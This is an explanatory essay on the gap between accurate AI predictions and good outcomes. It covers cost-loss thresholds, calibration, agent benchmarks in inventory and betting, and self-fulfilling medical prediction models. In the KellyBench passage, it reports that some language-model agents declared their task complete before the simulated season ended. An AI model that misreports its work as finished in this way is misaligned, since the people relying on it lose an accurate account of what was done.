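# Why accurate AI judgements fail to produce good outcomes once they drive actions

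## What an accurate judgement is worth before anyone acts on it

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on ten medical scenarios. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who used the same models to help them with the same scenarios named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

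A judgement is whatever a system concludes about the world, such as a prediction, a diagnosis or a probability. AI systems supply judgements to doctors, farmers and grid operators, and increasingly to other software that acts on them without a person in between. A judgement does good only through several further steps, which together make up an action pipeline. For example, a council has to decide each winter evening whether to salt its roads, and the judgement is a 30% chance of ice by morning. It reaches the duty officer through an interface, which might be a number on a screen or a text message saying "ice possible". The officer applies a decision rule, such as sending out the lorries whenever the chance is above 10%. The next step is execution, in which the lorries have to leave before the frost and take the right roads. The outcome is the number of crashes the next day, weighed against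 the cost of the salt. If an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools over many steps) replaces the officer, the stages stay the same, but the interface may be text passed between two programs, and the decision rule may be something the model learned in training that nobody wrote down.

Meteorologists have worked with a version of this idea for decades. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguished a forecast's quality, meaning how well it matches what then happens, from its value, meaning the benefit people get by using it to make decisions. Palmer and Richardson (2014) open their account in *Decisions, decisions…!* with Murphy's line "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value". In *Economics of weather impacts and weather forecasts*, Lazo describes the route from forecast to benefit as a "value chain". Weather services concentrate on producing the forecast, but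 Lazo argues that much of the value is added or lost later, in communication and in users' decisions.

### Ranking, calibration and the Brier score

Quality itself has more than one meaning, and the differences matter once somebody has to act.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher scores to cases that turn out positive than to cases that do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. If two ill patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.1, then three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

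Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, ice should form on about one in five of the evenings when the forecast chance of ice is 20%.

A model can have a high AUROC even when its probabilities are badly wrong, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 on data from 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, but a surgeon following the new numbers would advise even a woman at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

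A clinical model can rank patients as well as another model does but overestimate their risk. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, which other researchers had compared on 2 million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776, so they ranked patients almost equally well, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham 206. Someone choosing by AUROC alone would have picked NICE Framingham and sent nearly twice as many men for treatment.

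A risk score can also be as accurate as possible and still have a modest AUROC. *Risk prediction for individual patients* (Van Dalen, 2026) simulated 100,000 people, gave each a risk, and made events occur with exactly that probability. The AUROC was only 0.67, which many researchers would call poor or moderate, when the risks formed a bell curve around 50%, but it was 0.93 when they were bunched near 0 and 1. The score was perfect in both cases, and only the population differed. Van Dalen concludes that calibration should be the test for risk tools of this sort. That seems too strong on its own, because a forecaster who gives the long-run average every evening is perfectly calibrated but gives the council no information about tonight in particular.

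The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the ice comes and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. A low score is easy to get for uncommon events. If something happens 10% of the time, saying "10%" every time scores 0.09. Forecasters therefore often report a Brier *skill* score, which measures the improvement over a constant forecast like this.

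### When acting is worth the cost

None of these measures is enough to decide what to do. Van Calster and colleagues point out in their 2024 guidance that there is no AUROC above which a model becomes useful. Judging whether a model is useful requires knowing the benefits and drawbacks of acting on its output.

The simplest way to bring these in is the cost-loss model, which goes back to the meteorologist Anders Ångström in 1922 and which Murphy developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Suppose that acting costs C whatever happens, and that it wholly averts a loss L which the event would otherwise cause. If the event has probability p, then standing back costs p × L on average, while acting costs C. Acting is the cheaper course when p × L is greater than C, which is to say when

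p > C/L.

The threshold is the ratio C/L. Richardson derives this in *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and notes that it holds only if the probabilities are reliable or are corrected first.

Suppose a system gives 100 cases a 5% risk and another 100 a 30% risk, and 5 events occur in the first group and 30 in the second, exactly as predicted. Acting on a case costs 10, and an event that nobody guarded against costs 100. The threshold for acting is therefore a risk of 10/100, or 10%.

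| Rule | Cases acted on | Cost of acting | Losses suffered | Total | Cases classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on nobody | 0 | 0 | 3,500 | 3,500 | 82.5% |
| Act on everybody | 200 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 17.5% |
| Act above 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 62.5% |
| Perfect foresight | 35 | 350 | 0 | 350 | 100% |

Many programs turn a probability into a yes or a no at 0.5 unless somebody changes the setting. No case here reaches 0.5, so a program with that setting would protect nobody, at a total cost of 3,500 (the first row of the table). Using the perfectly calibrated forecast this way is worse than having no forecast. Someone who knew only that 35 of the 200 cases come to harm, a rate of 0.175, would see that this is above the 0.1 threshold, protect everybody and pay 2,000.

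Judged by the share of cases classified correctly, shown in the last column, the rule that never acts beats the best available rule by twenty percentage points, even though it costs more than twice as much. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains that this happens because classification accuracy treats a missed event and a false alarm as equally bad, which amounts to assuming a cost ratio of one half. Flores, Schiff and colleagues also used a language model to go through 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three, appearing in more than half of the papers there that evaluated binary classifiers, while the Brier score appeared in fewer than 15%. The language model will have misfiled some papers, but the gap is wide.

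Real cost ratios are seldom near one half. Richardson collects published estimates for users of weather forecasts: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Medical figures are of a similar order. Doctors who use ADNEX often work with a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. When asked, clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. This range reflects differences in how harmful people think an unnecessary operation is, which a better model would not resolve.

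The rule also shows why calibration matters more for acting than for ranking. A second system that gave exactly a quarter of each correct probability, 1.25% for the first 100 cases and 7.5% for the rest, would have the same AUROC as before, about 0.72 if ties count as half. But every case would fall below the 0.1 threshold, so a user who followed the correct rule would act on none of them and lose 3,500.

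### Actions that work only part of the time

So far the action has always worked. Few do. If it prevents the loss in only a fraction e of the cases where the event would have struck, then acting saves p × e × L on average, and the condition becomes

p > C/(e × L).

More generally, Richardson says the relevant ratio is the cost of acting divided by the part of the loss that acting can prevent. In the example, an action that works half the time has a threshold of 0.2. Acting on the 30% group is still right, though the total rises to 3,000. Acting on everybody now costs 3,750, which is more than doing nothing costs. If the action works a quarter of the time, the threshold is 0.4 and no case reaches it, so the forecast has no value under any rule, even though it is as accurate as before.

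Capacity has a comparable effect. If staff can reach only 50 of the 100 cases above the threshold, the total rises from 1,500 to 2,500. Reaching the other 50 would bring it back to 1,500 without any change to the model. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares better prediction with more screening capacity in public programmes that look for the people most in need. It finds, both in theory and in a real case, that prediction is not always the most important part.

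The model counts only average expense, but a person who could not survive the loss L may sensibly pay for protection even when the probability of that loss is below C/L. Richardson handles this by replacing money with utility, a number for how good or bad each result is for the person concerned, and the rule keeps its form. A harder problem is that cases may not be independent. Losses can compound when one bad event follows another, and people stop heeding warnings after repeated false alarms. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* includes both effects in a comparison of physics-based and data-driven forecasts for cities, and what can be concluded from forecast skill often changes substantially with the assumptions about them. The threshold C/L is a starting point for a single decision, but a long series of decisions may need something more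 elaborate.

### One forecast, many users

Because the threshold belongs to the user, the same forecast can be valuable to one person and worthless to another. Richardson measures value on a scale where 0 is the best one can do knowing only the long-run frequency of the event and 1 is perfect foresight:

value = (expense without forecast − expense with forecast) / (expense without forecast − expense with perfect foresight).

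For the 200 cases, the correct threshold gives (2,000 − 1,500)/(2,000 − 350), or about 0.30. The threshold of 0.5 gives about −0.91.

On this scale, a yes-or-no forecast is useful only to people within a narrow range of cost ratios. In the winter of 2001–02, ECMWF's single forecast of rain five days ahead gave users with a cost ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of perfect foresight, but it had no value for those below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probabilities from the centre's ensemble, a set of forecasts run from slightly different starting points, were more valuable for all users and helped many whom the single forecast could not, because each user could choose their own threshold for acting. A recent AI system shows the same pattern. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) converted Aardvark Weather, a neural network that issues one forecast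 with no indication of uncertainty, into an ensemble. For unusually high or low readings ten days ahead, the peak value was 0.07 for the original and 0.32 for the ensemble. Part of that gain must come from more accurate forecasts, because the conversion also cut the average error by 11%.

The Brier skill score comes close to summing up a forecast's value across all users in a single number. Palmer and Richardson credit Murphy with proving in 1966 that it equals the average value over users whose cost ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Real users' cost ratios are not spread evenly, as the raisin driers and orchardists show. For heavy rain, which occurred 2% of the time, Richardson found a Brier skill score of 0.06 and a skill score built on the ROC curve of 0.65. The first score makes the forecast look nearly useless and the second makes it look good. Both are correct, because the forecast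 was worth a great deal to people with low cost ratios and nothing to most others. Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over the cost ratios that are plausible for the decision, which seems sensible where experts can at least agree on a range.

Which of two forecasting systems is better can depend on the user. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared a machine-learning weather model, ArchesWeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the decision whether to protect crops from frost. Fifteen days ahead, the two had similar scores on standard measures for temperature. Decisions based on the machine-learning model cost up to 15% less for hardy plants, which die only in severe cold, but up to 11% more for plants sensitive to mild cold. The standard scores did not show this reversal. The percentages don't measure actual savings, because the costs were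 plausible but invented and the simulated farmers always chose the best action given the forecast.

Those ideal farmers had the right forecast, knew their own costs and acted at once. Real pipelines lose value at many points, and people cannot tell from a bad result alone whether the judgement or the action was at fault. The system may predict something other than what the decision depends on. The probability, or the uncertainty around it, may not reach whoever must act. The system may act when it should hold back, fail to act when it should, or act at the wrong time. It may choose the wrong option or stake too much on the right one. A correct alarm may lead to an intervention that does no good or does harm. An AI agent may also reach the right conclusion and then do something else.

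## Telling a failure of judgement from a failure of action

In the 200-case example, a bill of 3,500 could come from a threshold of 0.5, from risk estimates that are four times too low, or from staff who never carry out correct instructions. The first would require changing the threshold, the second recalibrating the model, and the third talking with the staff.

Comparing the bill with the result of perfect foresight gives a single number for two different losses, one from what the user could not have known and one from how the user acted. Perfect foresight would have cost 350, which is 3,150 less than the user with the 0.5 setting paid. But no rule applied to this forecast could have cost less than 1,500. So 1,150 of the excess came from what the forecast left unknown, and 2,000 came from how the user acted on it.

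To tell the two apart, we need a fair reference, which is a decision-maker that has exactly the agent's information and uses it as well as possible. In the example, this is the rule of acting above 0.1, and its losses are easy to calculate. A fair reference is much harder to find for an agent that works for months in a world it can only partly observe. Deb and Krishnan (2026) note in *STOCKTAKE* that RetailBench, a simulated shop used to test agents, compares them with a policy that reads the simulator's hidden data. Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, offers a human result for comparison but no reference policy.

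### An inventory task with a fair reference

Deb and Krishnan designed a task for which a fair reference can be computed. The agent orders stock for a European electronics importer for 26 weeks and has to keep the total cost down. It starts with 80 units, and customers want about 20 a week. Sea freight through the Suez Canal costs about $4 a unit and takes three weeks. Air freight costs $15 a unit, takes one week and is limited to 20 units a week. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20, and each unit in the warehouse or at sea costs $1 a week. The agent can also fix the freight rate in advance, inspect a delivery for defects or change supplier. It must give a written reason for every weekly order, so each run produces 26 statements of what the agent believed.

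Six hidden factors drive the costs: customer demand, the health of the main supplier, the freight market, congestion at the port, the quality of the goods and the state of the canal. Each moves at random between a normal state and one or more stressed states. The agent sees only symptoms, such as sales figures and ships' waiting times, and some of these are designed to mislead. The supplier's scorecard shows a grade one step better than the true one, and canal traffic drops just as sharply in a false alarm as in the first week of a real closure.

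The agent's actions do not affect the six factors, so the random seed, the number that starts the simulation, fixes every shock and every noisy reading in advance. Different decision-makers can therefore face the same 26 weeks.

This independence also makes the fair reference possible. For each factor, a program called a Bayes filter stores a probability for every possible state and updates it each week from the same readings the agent receives. The reference policy then draws about 200 possible futures from these probabilities, tries a short list of actions in each, and chooses the action that costs least overall. The floor of the scale is a textbook rule that doesn't use the symptoms and tops up stock plus shipments under way to about 93 units every week.

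Deb and Krishnan place each run between these two:

skill = (cost of floor − cost of agent) / (cost of floor − cost of reference).

On seed 1, the floor cost $9,101, the reference averaged $6,932, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Claude's skill was (9,101 − 8,539)/(9,101 − 6,932), or 0.26, which means it achieved about a quarter of the savings that the reference made by reading the symptoms. The formula has the same form as Richardson's measure of forecast value, but uses the fair reference instead of perfect foresight. A run can score above 1 because the reference is best on average but not in every case. It scores below 0 if it costs more than ignoring the symptoms.

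### Similar diagnoses, very different costs

Four language models each played 50 seeds and faced 283 stress episodes, which are unbroken runs of weeks in which one factor is stressed. Another language model read each agent's written reasons and recorded which factors the agent had named as a current problem.

| Model | Episodes named | Mean delay (weeks) | Mean skill | Seeds cheaper than floor | Shortage rate, diagnosed weeks | Shortage rate, undiagnosed weeks |
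|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 26% | 11% |

All four models named 84–88% of the episodes, usually in the week they began. But their skill ranged from 0.62 to −0.23, and the two models that fell below the floor were the quickest to name a problem. DeepSeek's median skill was 0.15, but a minority of very expensive runs lowered its average considerably. Grok is the clearer case, because more than half its runs cost more than a rule that ignores the symptoms.

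The agents' written reasons suggest two opposite failures. Claude Sonnet 5 held back orders on seed 1, the run that scored 0.26. In week 16 it correctly noted congestion at the port and skipped its sea order. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, but it treated 104 units in transit as ample cover even though they were stuck behind the congestion it had identified. It ordered nothing by sea from week 22 to week 24. The warehouse was empty at the end of four consecutive weeks, at a cost of $660 to $823 a week. The reference policy had kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port cleared.

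DeepSeek-V4-Pro overspent on seed 25, where the canal closed for only two weeks. Within two weeks of a correct diagnosis, it had locked in its freight rate for four weeks, flown in extra units and ordered 80 more by sea. It already had 117 units on the way, and customers were buying about 20 a week. It kept paying for the surplus after the canal reopened, and the run scored −1.45.

One model can fail both ways. Claude Sonnet 5 fell below the floor on nine seeds, and on each one it spent more on air freight alone than its whole excess over the floor. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption, so the model was paying too much to solve real problems. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. On 87% of the seeds where freight prices spiked, it never fixed its freight rate, even though it mentioned the spikes in its reasons. Deb and Krishnan did not break down the costs for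 the two weakest models, and inferred overspending from individual runs and the low shortage rates.

### How far the evidence goes

Researchers call it a knowing–doing gap when an agent states or holds a correct belief but does not act on it well. Deb and Krishnan report a knowing–doing rate, the share of correctly diagnosed stress weeks that still end in a shortage. This rate was between 34% and 43% for every model on seeds that combined long port congestion with rising demand.

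This rate is not the share of weeks in which an agent knew what was wrong and failed to act. In the last two columns of the table, every model ran short more often in the weeks it diagnosed than in those it missed, because the worst weeks are the easiest to notice and the hardest to get through. A shortage may also result from an order placed, or not placed, three weeks earlier. The rate leaves out overspending, which is why Grok can have the lowest rate of the four models and the second-worst skill.

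The written reasons give only a lower bound on what the models detected, since a model may track a factor without mentioning it. If that happened often, the models detected more than the figures suggest, which strengthens the case that the failure lay in their actions. Each model played each seed only once, so a single score such as −1.45 could easily change on a second try. But average skill varied by 0.85 across the models, while detection varied by only four percentage points, and the spread in skill is probably too large to be noise.

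A more serious difficulty is that the reference uses the true parameters of the simulation. For example, its filter contains the exact chance that a congested port will still be congested next week, whereas the agent's instructions describe congestion only in words. Part of the agent's shortfall therefore still comes from missing knowledge rather than from a failure to act on what it knew. An agent can identify the congestion correctly and still be wrong about how long it will last. Deb and Krishnan treat the freeze on seed 1 as a failure of action, but one could equally call it a bad forecast of when the trapped goods would arrive. The right order size depends on the next several weeks, so checking whether the agent named the problem is only a coarse test of its judgement. The experiment shows that these models rarely fail to notice trouble, but not how well they predict its course.

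### When the forecast is to blame after all

In one study of football betting, the visible mistakes are in execution, but they are not the main cause of failure. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) put five language models through a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season, five times each. The models had decades of match results, detailed player statistics and bookmakers' odds. They wrote their own forecasting programs and bet from a bankroll, with at least one bet required on each of about 120 matchdays, though it could be for a penny.

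Every model lost money on average, from 7.9% of the bankroll for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5. Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit.

These runs contain many apparent examples of a knowing–doing gap. In 7 of the 25, the agent wrote code for the Kelly rule, a formula that sets the size of a bet from the probability and the odds, but never called it when betting. In one of those 7, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct version but kept garbling its commands, and it accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. GLM-5 wrote three critiques of its own work in a single run and correctly blamed its losses partly on using a fixed 25% chance of a draw, but it didn't change its forecasts. In 8 runs, the agent declared its task complete before the season ended.

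Even so, Grady and colleagues call forecasts worse than the market's "the fundamental driver" of the losses. Their evidence is the log loss, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. As with the Brier score, lower is better. On the bets they placed, all five models had a higher log loss than the bookmakers' odds:

| Model | Log loss above the market's | Average return |
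|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.016 | −7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | −11.2% |
| GLM-5 | 0.054 | −51.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.068 | −66.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.080 | −89.6% |

The worse a model's forecasts were, the more it lost. Five models are too few to prove that poor forecasts caused the losses, especially as the weaker forecasters also tended to size their bets badly. But there is a theoretical reason to expect the pattern, because a bettor who follows the Kelly rule gains in the long run only if their probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's. The bookmaker's margin, about 5% here, makes gains harder still.

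In the opening match of one Claude Opus 4.6 run, the staking code worked correctly but acted on a bad forecast. The agent's model gave newly promoted Burnley a 40% chance of beating Manchester City, the champions, while the bookmakers' odds implied 12.5%. The code staked £17 of the agent's initial £220 on Burnley, who lost. Given a probability of 12.5%, the same code would have staked nothing. The agent later rebuilt its forecasts around the bookmakers' odds and recovered from £135 to £219.

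So calling the unused Kelly code in those seven runs might have prevented some bankruptcies, but it would still have sized bets using advantages that did not exist. An apparent execution failure can be a forecasting failure, and fixing only the execution would then make an agent follow its bad forecasts more closely.

Bet sizes still determined how fast the agents lost money. One GPT-5.4 agent worked out that its forecasts were slightly worse than the market's, with a log loss of 0.974 against 0.971, and cut its bets to a penny for 60% of the matchdays. In their conclusion, Grady and colleagues put more weight on the agents' failure to monitor and correct their own actions. Better forecasts may have been possible from the same data, since a person with two years' experience of football models, given a week to build one, made a 5.1% profit on 39 bets. This is weak evidence because it covers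 a single season and the person's own model implied a 38% chance of losing money.

### Finding the faulty stage

Newer models raise the same problem. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) had agents build models to predict futures prices and then stake virtual money on them over four rounds. The researchers hid the names and dates in the data so that the agents could not rely on remembered market history. Each prediction model received a score between −1 and 1 in each round, and the agent gained or lost its stake times the score. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 returned 20.2% on average, those on Kimi K3 11.1%, and those on GPT-5.6 Sol 2.2%. Half of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents never staked anything, which looks like a plain failure to act.

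Diagnosis should start by scoring the judgements alone, which means recording each probability before the agent acts and comparing its accuracy with that of a simple alternative, such as the market price. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) did this for four models on all 104 matches of the tournament. The models picked the same most likely result in 92% of the matches. Their Brier scores, summed over win, draw and loss, ranged from 0.471 to 0.483, compared with 0.469 for the market (lower is better). Yet their returns on bets ranged from −18% to +10%. With forecasts this similar, most of the difference must come from how they bet, or from luck. Luck probably played a large part in the profits, because no model forecast better than the market and favourites won more often than their odds implied. Betting $100 on the favourite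 in every match would have made $1,041, more than any of the four models made.

Whether a failure counts as one of judgement or of action can depend on when the judgement is scored. In the futures experiment, the agents could test their models on a practice year, which turned out to run against the longer history. Eight agents responded by inverting their predictions, five of them despite good results on data they had set aside themselves. Of the 25 stakes placed on inverted predictions, 24 lost. These were bad forecasts if scored as submitted, but many would have been good forecasts that the agent misused if scored before the inversion.

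The next step is to keep the judgements fixed and replay them under other decision rules. Bencsik and colleagues recalculated what each agent would have earned by staking its whole balance every round, split equally among its models. They then divided the gap between two groups of agents into staking, missed rounds and prediction quality. GPT-5.6 Sol trailed Opus 5.5 by 18.1 points, of which they attribute 0.6 to staking, 4.8 to missed rounds and nearly all the rest to weaker predictions. The 9.1-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 splits almost evenly, with 2.5 points for staking, 3.6 for missed rounds and 3.0 for predictions.

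The split between the two failures depends on which one is subtracted first. Fully staked, GPT-5.6 Sol's models would have returned 7.3% for agents that took part in every round, but only about 2.5% on average once missed rounds are counted. With weak predictions, missed rounds therefore lower the return by 4.8 points. If they lowered the return by the same proportion for models as good as Opus 5.5's, which would have returned 19.9%, the loss would be about 13 points, and weaker predictions would account for only about 4. Because the two effects multiply, repairing either fault alone would gain less than 5 points on these figures, while repairing both would gain about 17.

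Replays need large samples too. *ForecastGym* (2026) scored the same trades by four recent models under two rules. Selling at the next checkpoint lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar staked, and holding until the question was settled lost 4 to 6 cents. Holding looks better, but the 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Terra under that rule ran from a loss of 29 cents to a gain of 19. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) also kept the forecaster fixed and got better results with explicit rules for choosing and sizing trades, but its sample was modest too. Changing the rules can also show that the judgements are the weak point. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), risk rules changed how much money the agents invested, but their choice of shares remained no better than chance.

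A fair reference then shows how much better anyone could have done with the same information. An exact reference is rarely available outside a simulation built for the purpose, but a simple rule, such as a flat stake or a fixed reorder level, can always serve as a lower bound. The benchmark in the futures experiment returned 28.2%, more than any agent, but it may not be a fair reference, because the company that runs the platform built it and may know things about the data that the agents could not.

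Traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent wrote and did, are best read last. They can explain a number, but vivid mistakes in them easily distract from a dull cause such as a slightly worse log loss. In the futures experiment, the traces showed what the scores could not, which was why some agents with full freedom over their models and stakes never staked. These agents had ended their turn while still building their models, and nothing restarted them. They had not judged the bets to be poor or decided to hold back. A single trace is also only one sample of a wide range of behaviour. Bencsik and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two models takes 17 runs of each.

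## Checking that the prediction answers the question the action poses

An accurate prediction can still be about the wrong thing. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients outside hospital. One model learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others, which was true in the records. The talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that patients with asthma got care quickly and were treated aggressively, which lowered their risk below that of the general population. If a hospital had used the prediction to send these patients home, they would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk.

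In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) lists similar patterns in which a history of heart disease or chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana considers such a model good for a health insurer but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. The insurer wants to know how patients will fare under the care they are going to get, while a doctor deciding whom to send home needs to know how they would fare without that care.

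### Risk with and without the action

The cost-loss rule says to act when p is greater than C/L, where p is the probability of the loss *if nobody acts*. Records of times when somebody did act give a different probability. If a council has salted its roads on every freezing night for twenty years, its records may show few crashes on those nights, and a model trained on them would predict that freezing nights are fairly safe.

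Statisticians write Y₁ for what happens to a person who gets the treatment and Y₀ for what happens to the same person without it. An ordinary prediction model estimates a patient's chance of survival given how doctors treated similar patients in the past. The decision whether to treat depends instead on the chance that Y₁ is survival minus the chance that Y₀ is survival, for patients with the same characteristics.

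Take 100 patients in each of two groups:

| Group | Survive if treated | Survive if untreated | Lives saved by treating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 80 | 75 | 5 |

The hospital has always treated everyone, so a model trained on its records correctly predicts 40% survival for group A and 80% for group B. The treatment is unpleasant and expensive, so the hospital reserves it for patients whose predicted survival is above 50%. Group A no longer gets it, and the number of survivors falls from 120 to 90. If the hospital had instead withdrawn the treatment from group B, it would have saved as much money and 115 patients would have lived.

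The model's predictions were correct for both groups. It ranked patients by their outlook, and the patients with the worst outlook happened to be the ones treatment helped most. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because the hospital had treated everyone and its records could not contain the figures of 10 and 75 for untreated patients.

### How harm can improve a model's score

A careful hospital would check the model again after adopting the new rule, and the model would appear to have improved. Its AUROC rises from 0.71, when everyone got the treatment, to 0.85 under the new rule, and its Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.17. The scores improve because thirty more people have died, and the model had already ranked them near the bottom, so it is now easier to tell the people who died from those who survived.

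In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues work out when an accurate model can be both harmful and self-fulfilling. They call a model harmful if some group does worse than before once people act on it, and self-fulfilling if its AUROC then stays the same or rises. Their example is radiotherapy for patients with terminal cancer. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so using a model to reserve treatment for those with the longest expected survival excludes them, although fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation.

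Their proof makes several assumptions. Treatment, outcome and the one characteristic that the model uses each have only two values. Doctors previously treated either everybody or nobody. The new rule treats one group and not the other, and the mix of patients stays the same. It follows that treatment changes for only one group, so any change in the AUROC must come from that group's outcomes. Whether a rise is good news then depends on what doctors did before and on whom the new rule treats:

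| New rule | Earlier practice | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Treated everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Treated no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treated everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treated no one | Harm | Benefit |

The example with groups A and B belongs in the first row, where a treatment that helps everybody guarantees a self-fulfilling model, however well the model ranked patients beforehand. The last row covers the more familiar use of a risk score, in which doctors start treating people at high risk. The model does harm there only if the treatment makes those people worse, which is rarer because regulators usually require evidence that a treatment helps on average. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated many combinations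 of risks and treatment effects, and found harmful models whose AUROC rose by more than 0.1 without any extreme effects.

Checking calibration would have exposed the problem in the example, since the model predicted 40% survival for group A and only 10% survived. But it would also have flagged a model that saved lives. Under the same assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be well calibrated both before and after its adoption only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Perfect calibration after adoption therefore suggests that the model was useless for the decision. The direction of the error is more informative, because survival below the prediction suggests harm and survival above it suggests benefit. Even this can mislead if something else changed at the same time, such as staffing or a new drug. Van Amsterdam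 and colleagues prefer a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen clinicians and not to others.

The table should not be used to judge a working system directly, because few hospitals have ever treated everybody or nobody, and real models use many characteristics. Unlike the proof, the mechanism requires only a rule that withholds something useful from people with a poor forecast. Doctors already use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. If stem-cell transplant patients fall below that threshold, their survival may worsen because they no longer get ECMO, and nobody would find out if the technology later improved enough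 to save them.

That loss of knowledge occurs even when the forecast was right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* separates prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. In the second kind, for example, a patient who would have died on the machine dies without it. Doctors see a death they predicted in both cases.

The direct remedy is to predict the outcome under each possible action and compare the predictions. This requires data in which similar people received different treatments. A large randomised trial provides such data if it recorded enough about each patient beforehand. Ordinary records are adequate only if they include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked frail, and nobody recorded who looked frail, the drug will seem to increase deaths. A model that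 predicts outcomes under different actions is also harder to test than an ordinary forecast, because each patient's outcome can be observed only under the treatment they received.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Since 2020, machine-learning researchers have called the general phenomenon performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines it as a situation in which making a prediction can change reality, and focuses on cases where the change affects what was predicted. The prediction may then make itself true, as for group A, or false.

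A good warning system makes its own predictions less accurate when people act on them to prevent the predicted harm. Suppose that 100 people have a 50% risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 10% risk, and a model identifies both groups correctly. Its AUROC is 0.74. Doctors give the first group a drug that prevents four in five of their heart attacks, so 10 people in each group have one. The model has helped to prevent 40 heart attacks, but its AUROC has dropped to 0.50, the same as guessing. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes this tension in medicine, where doctors often predict a condition in order to prevent it, and preventing it lowers the model's measured performance.

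A manager who saw only the second AUROC might withdraw the model, and the 40 heart attacks would return. Retraining it on the new records could be just as bad. The new model would predict a 10% risk for both groups, doctors would stop giving the drug to the first group, and half of them would have heart attacks again. Retraining therefore needs data on who took the drug. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests another partial remedy, giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, though this leaves less data to learn from.

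Retraining has a different effect on a self-fulfilling model. After the new rule, 10% of group A survive in the records. A model trained on those records would predict 10%, the hospital would go on withholding treatment, and 10% would survive again. Theorists call this performative stability, because the model accurately predicts the outcomes it helps to produce and further retraining changes nothing. The Brier score improves again, to 0.125. A stable model with excellent scores can therefore keep causing 30 deaths in every 200 patients, and the new data would not show that the model was causing them.

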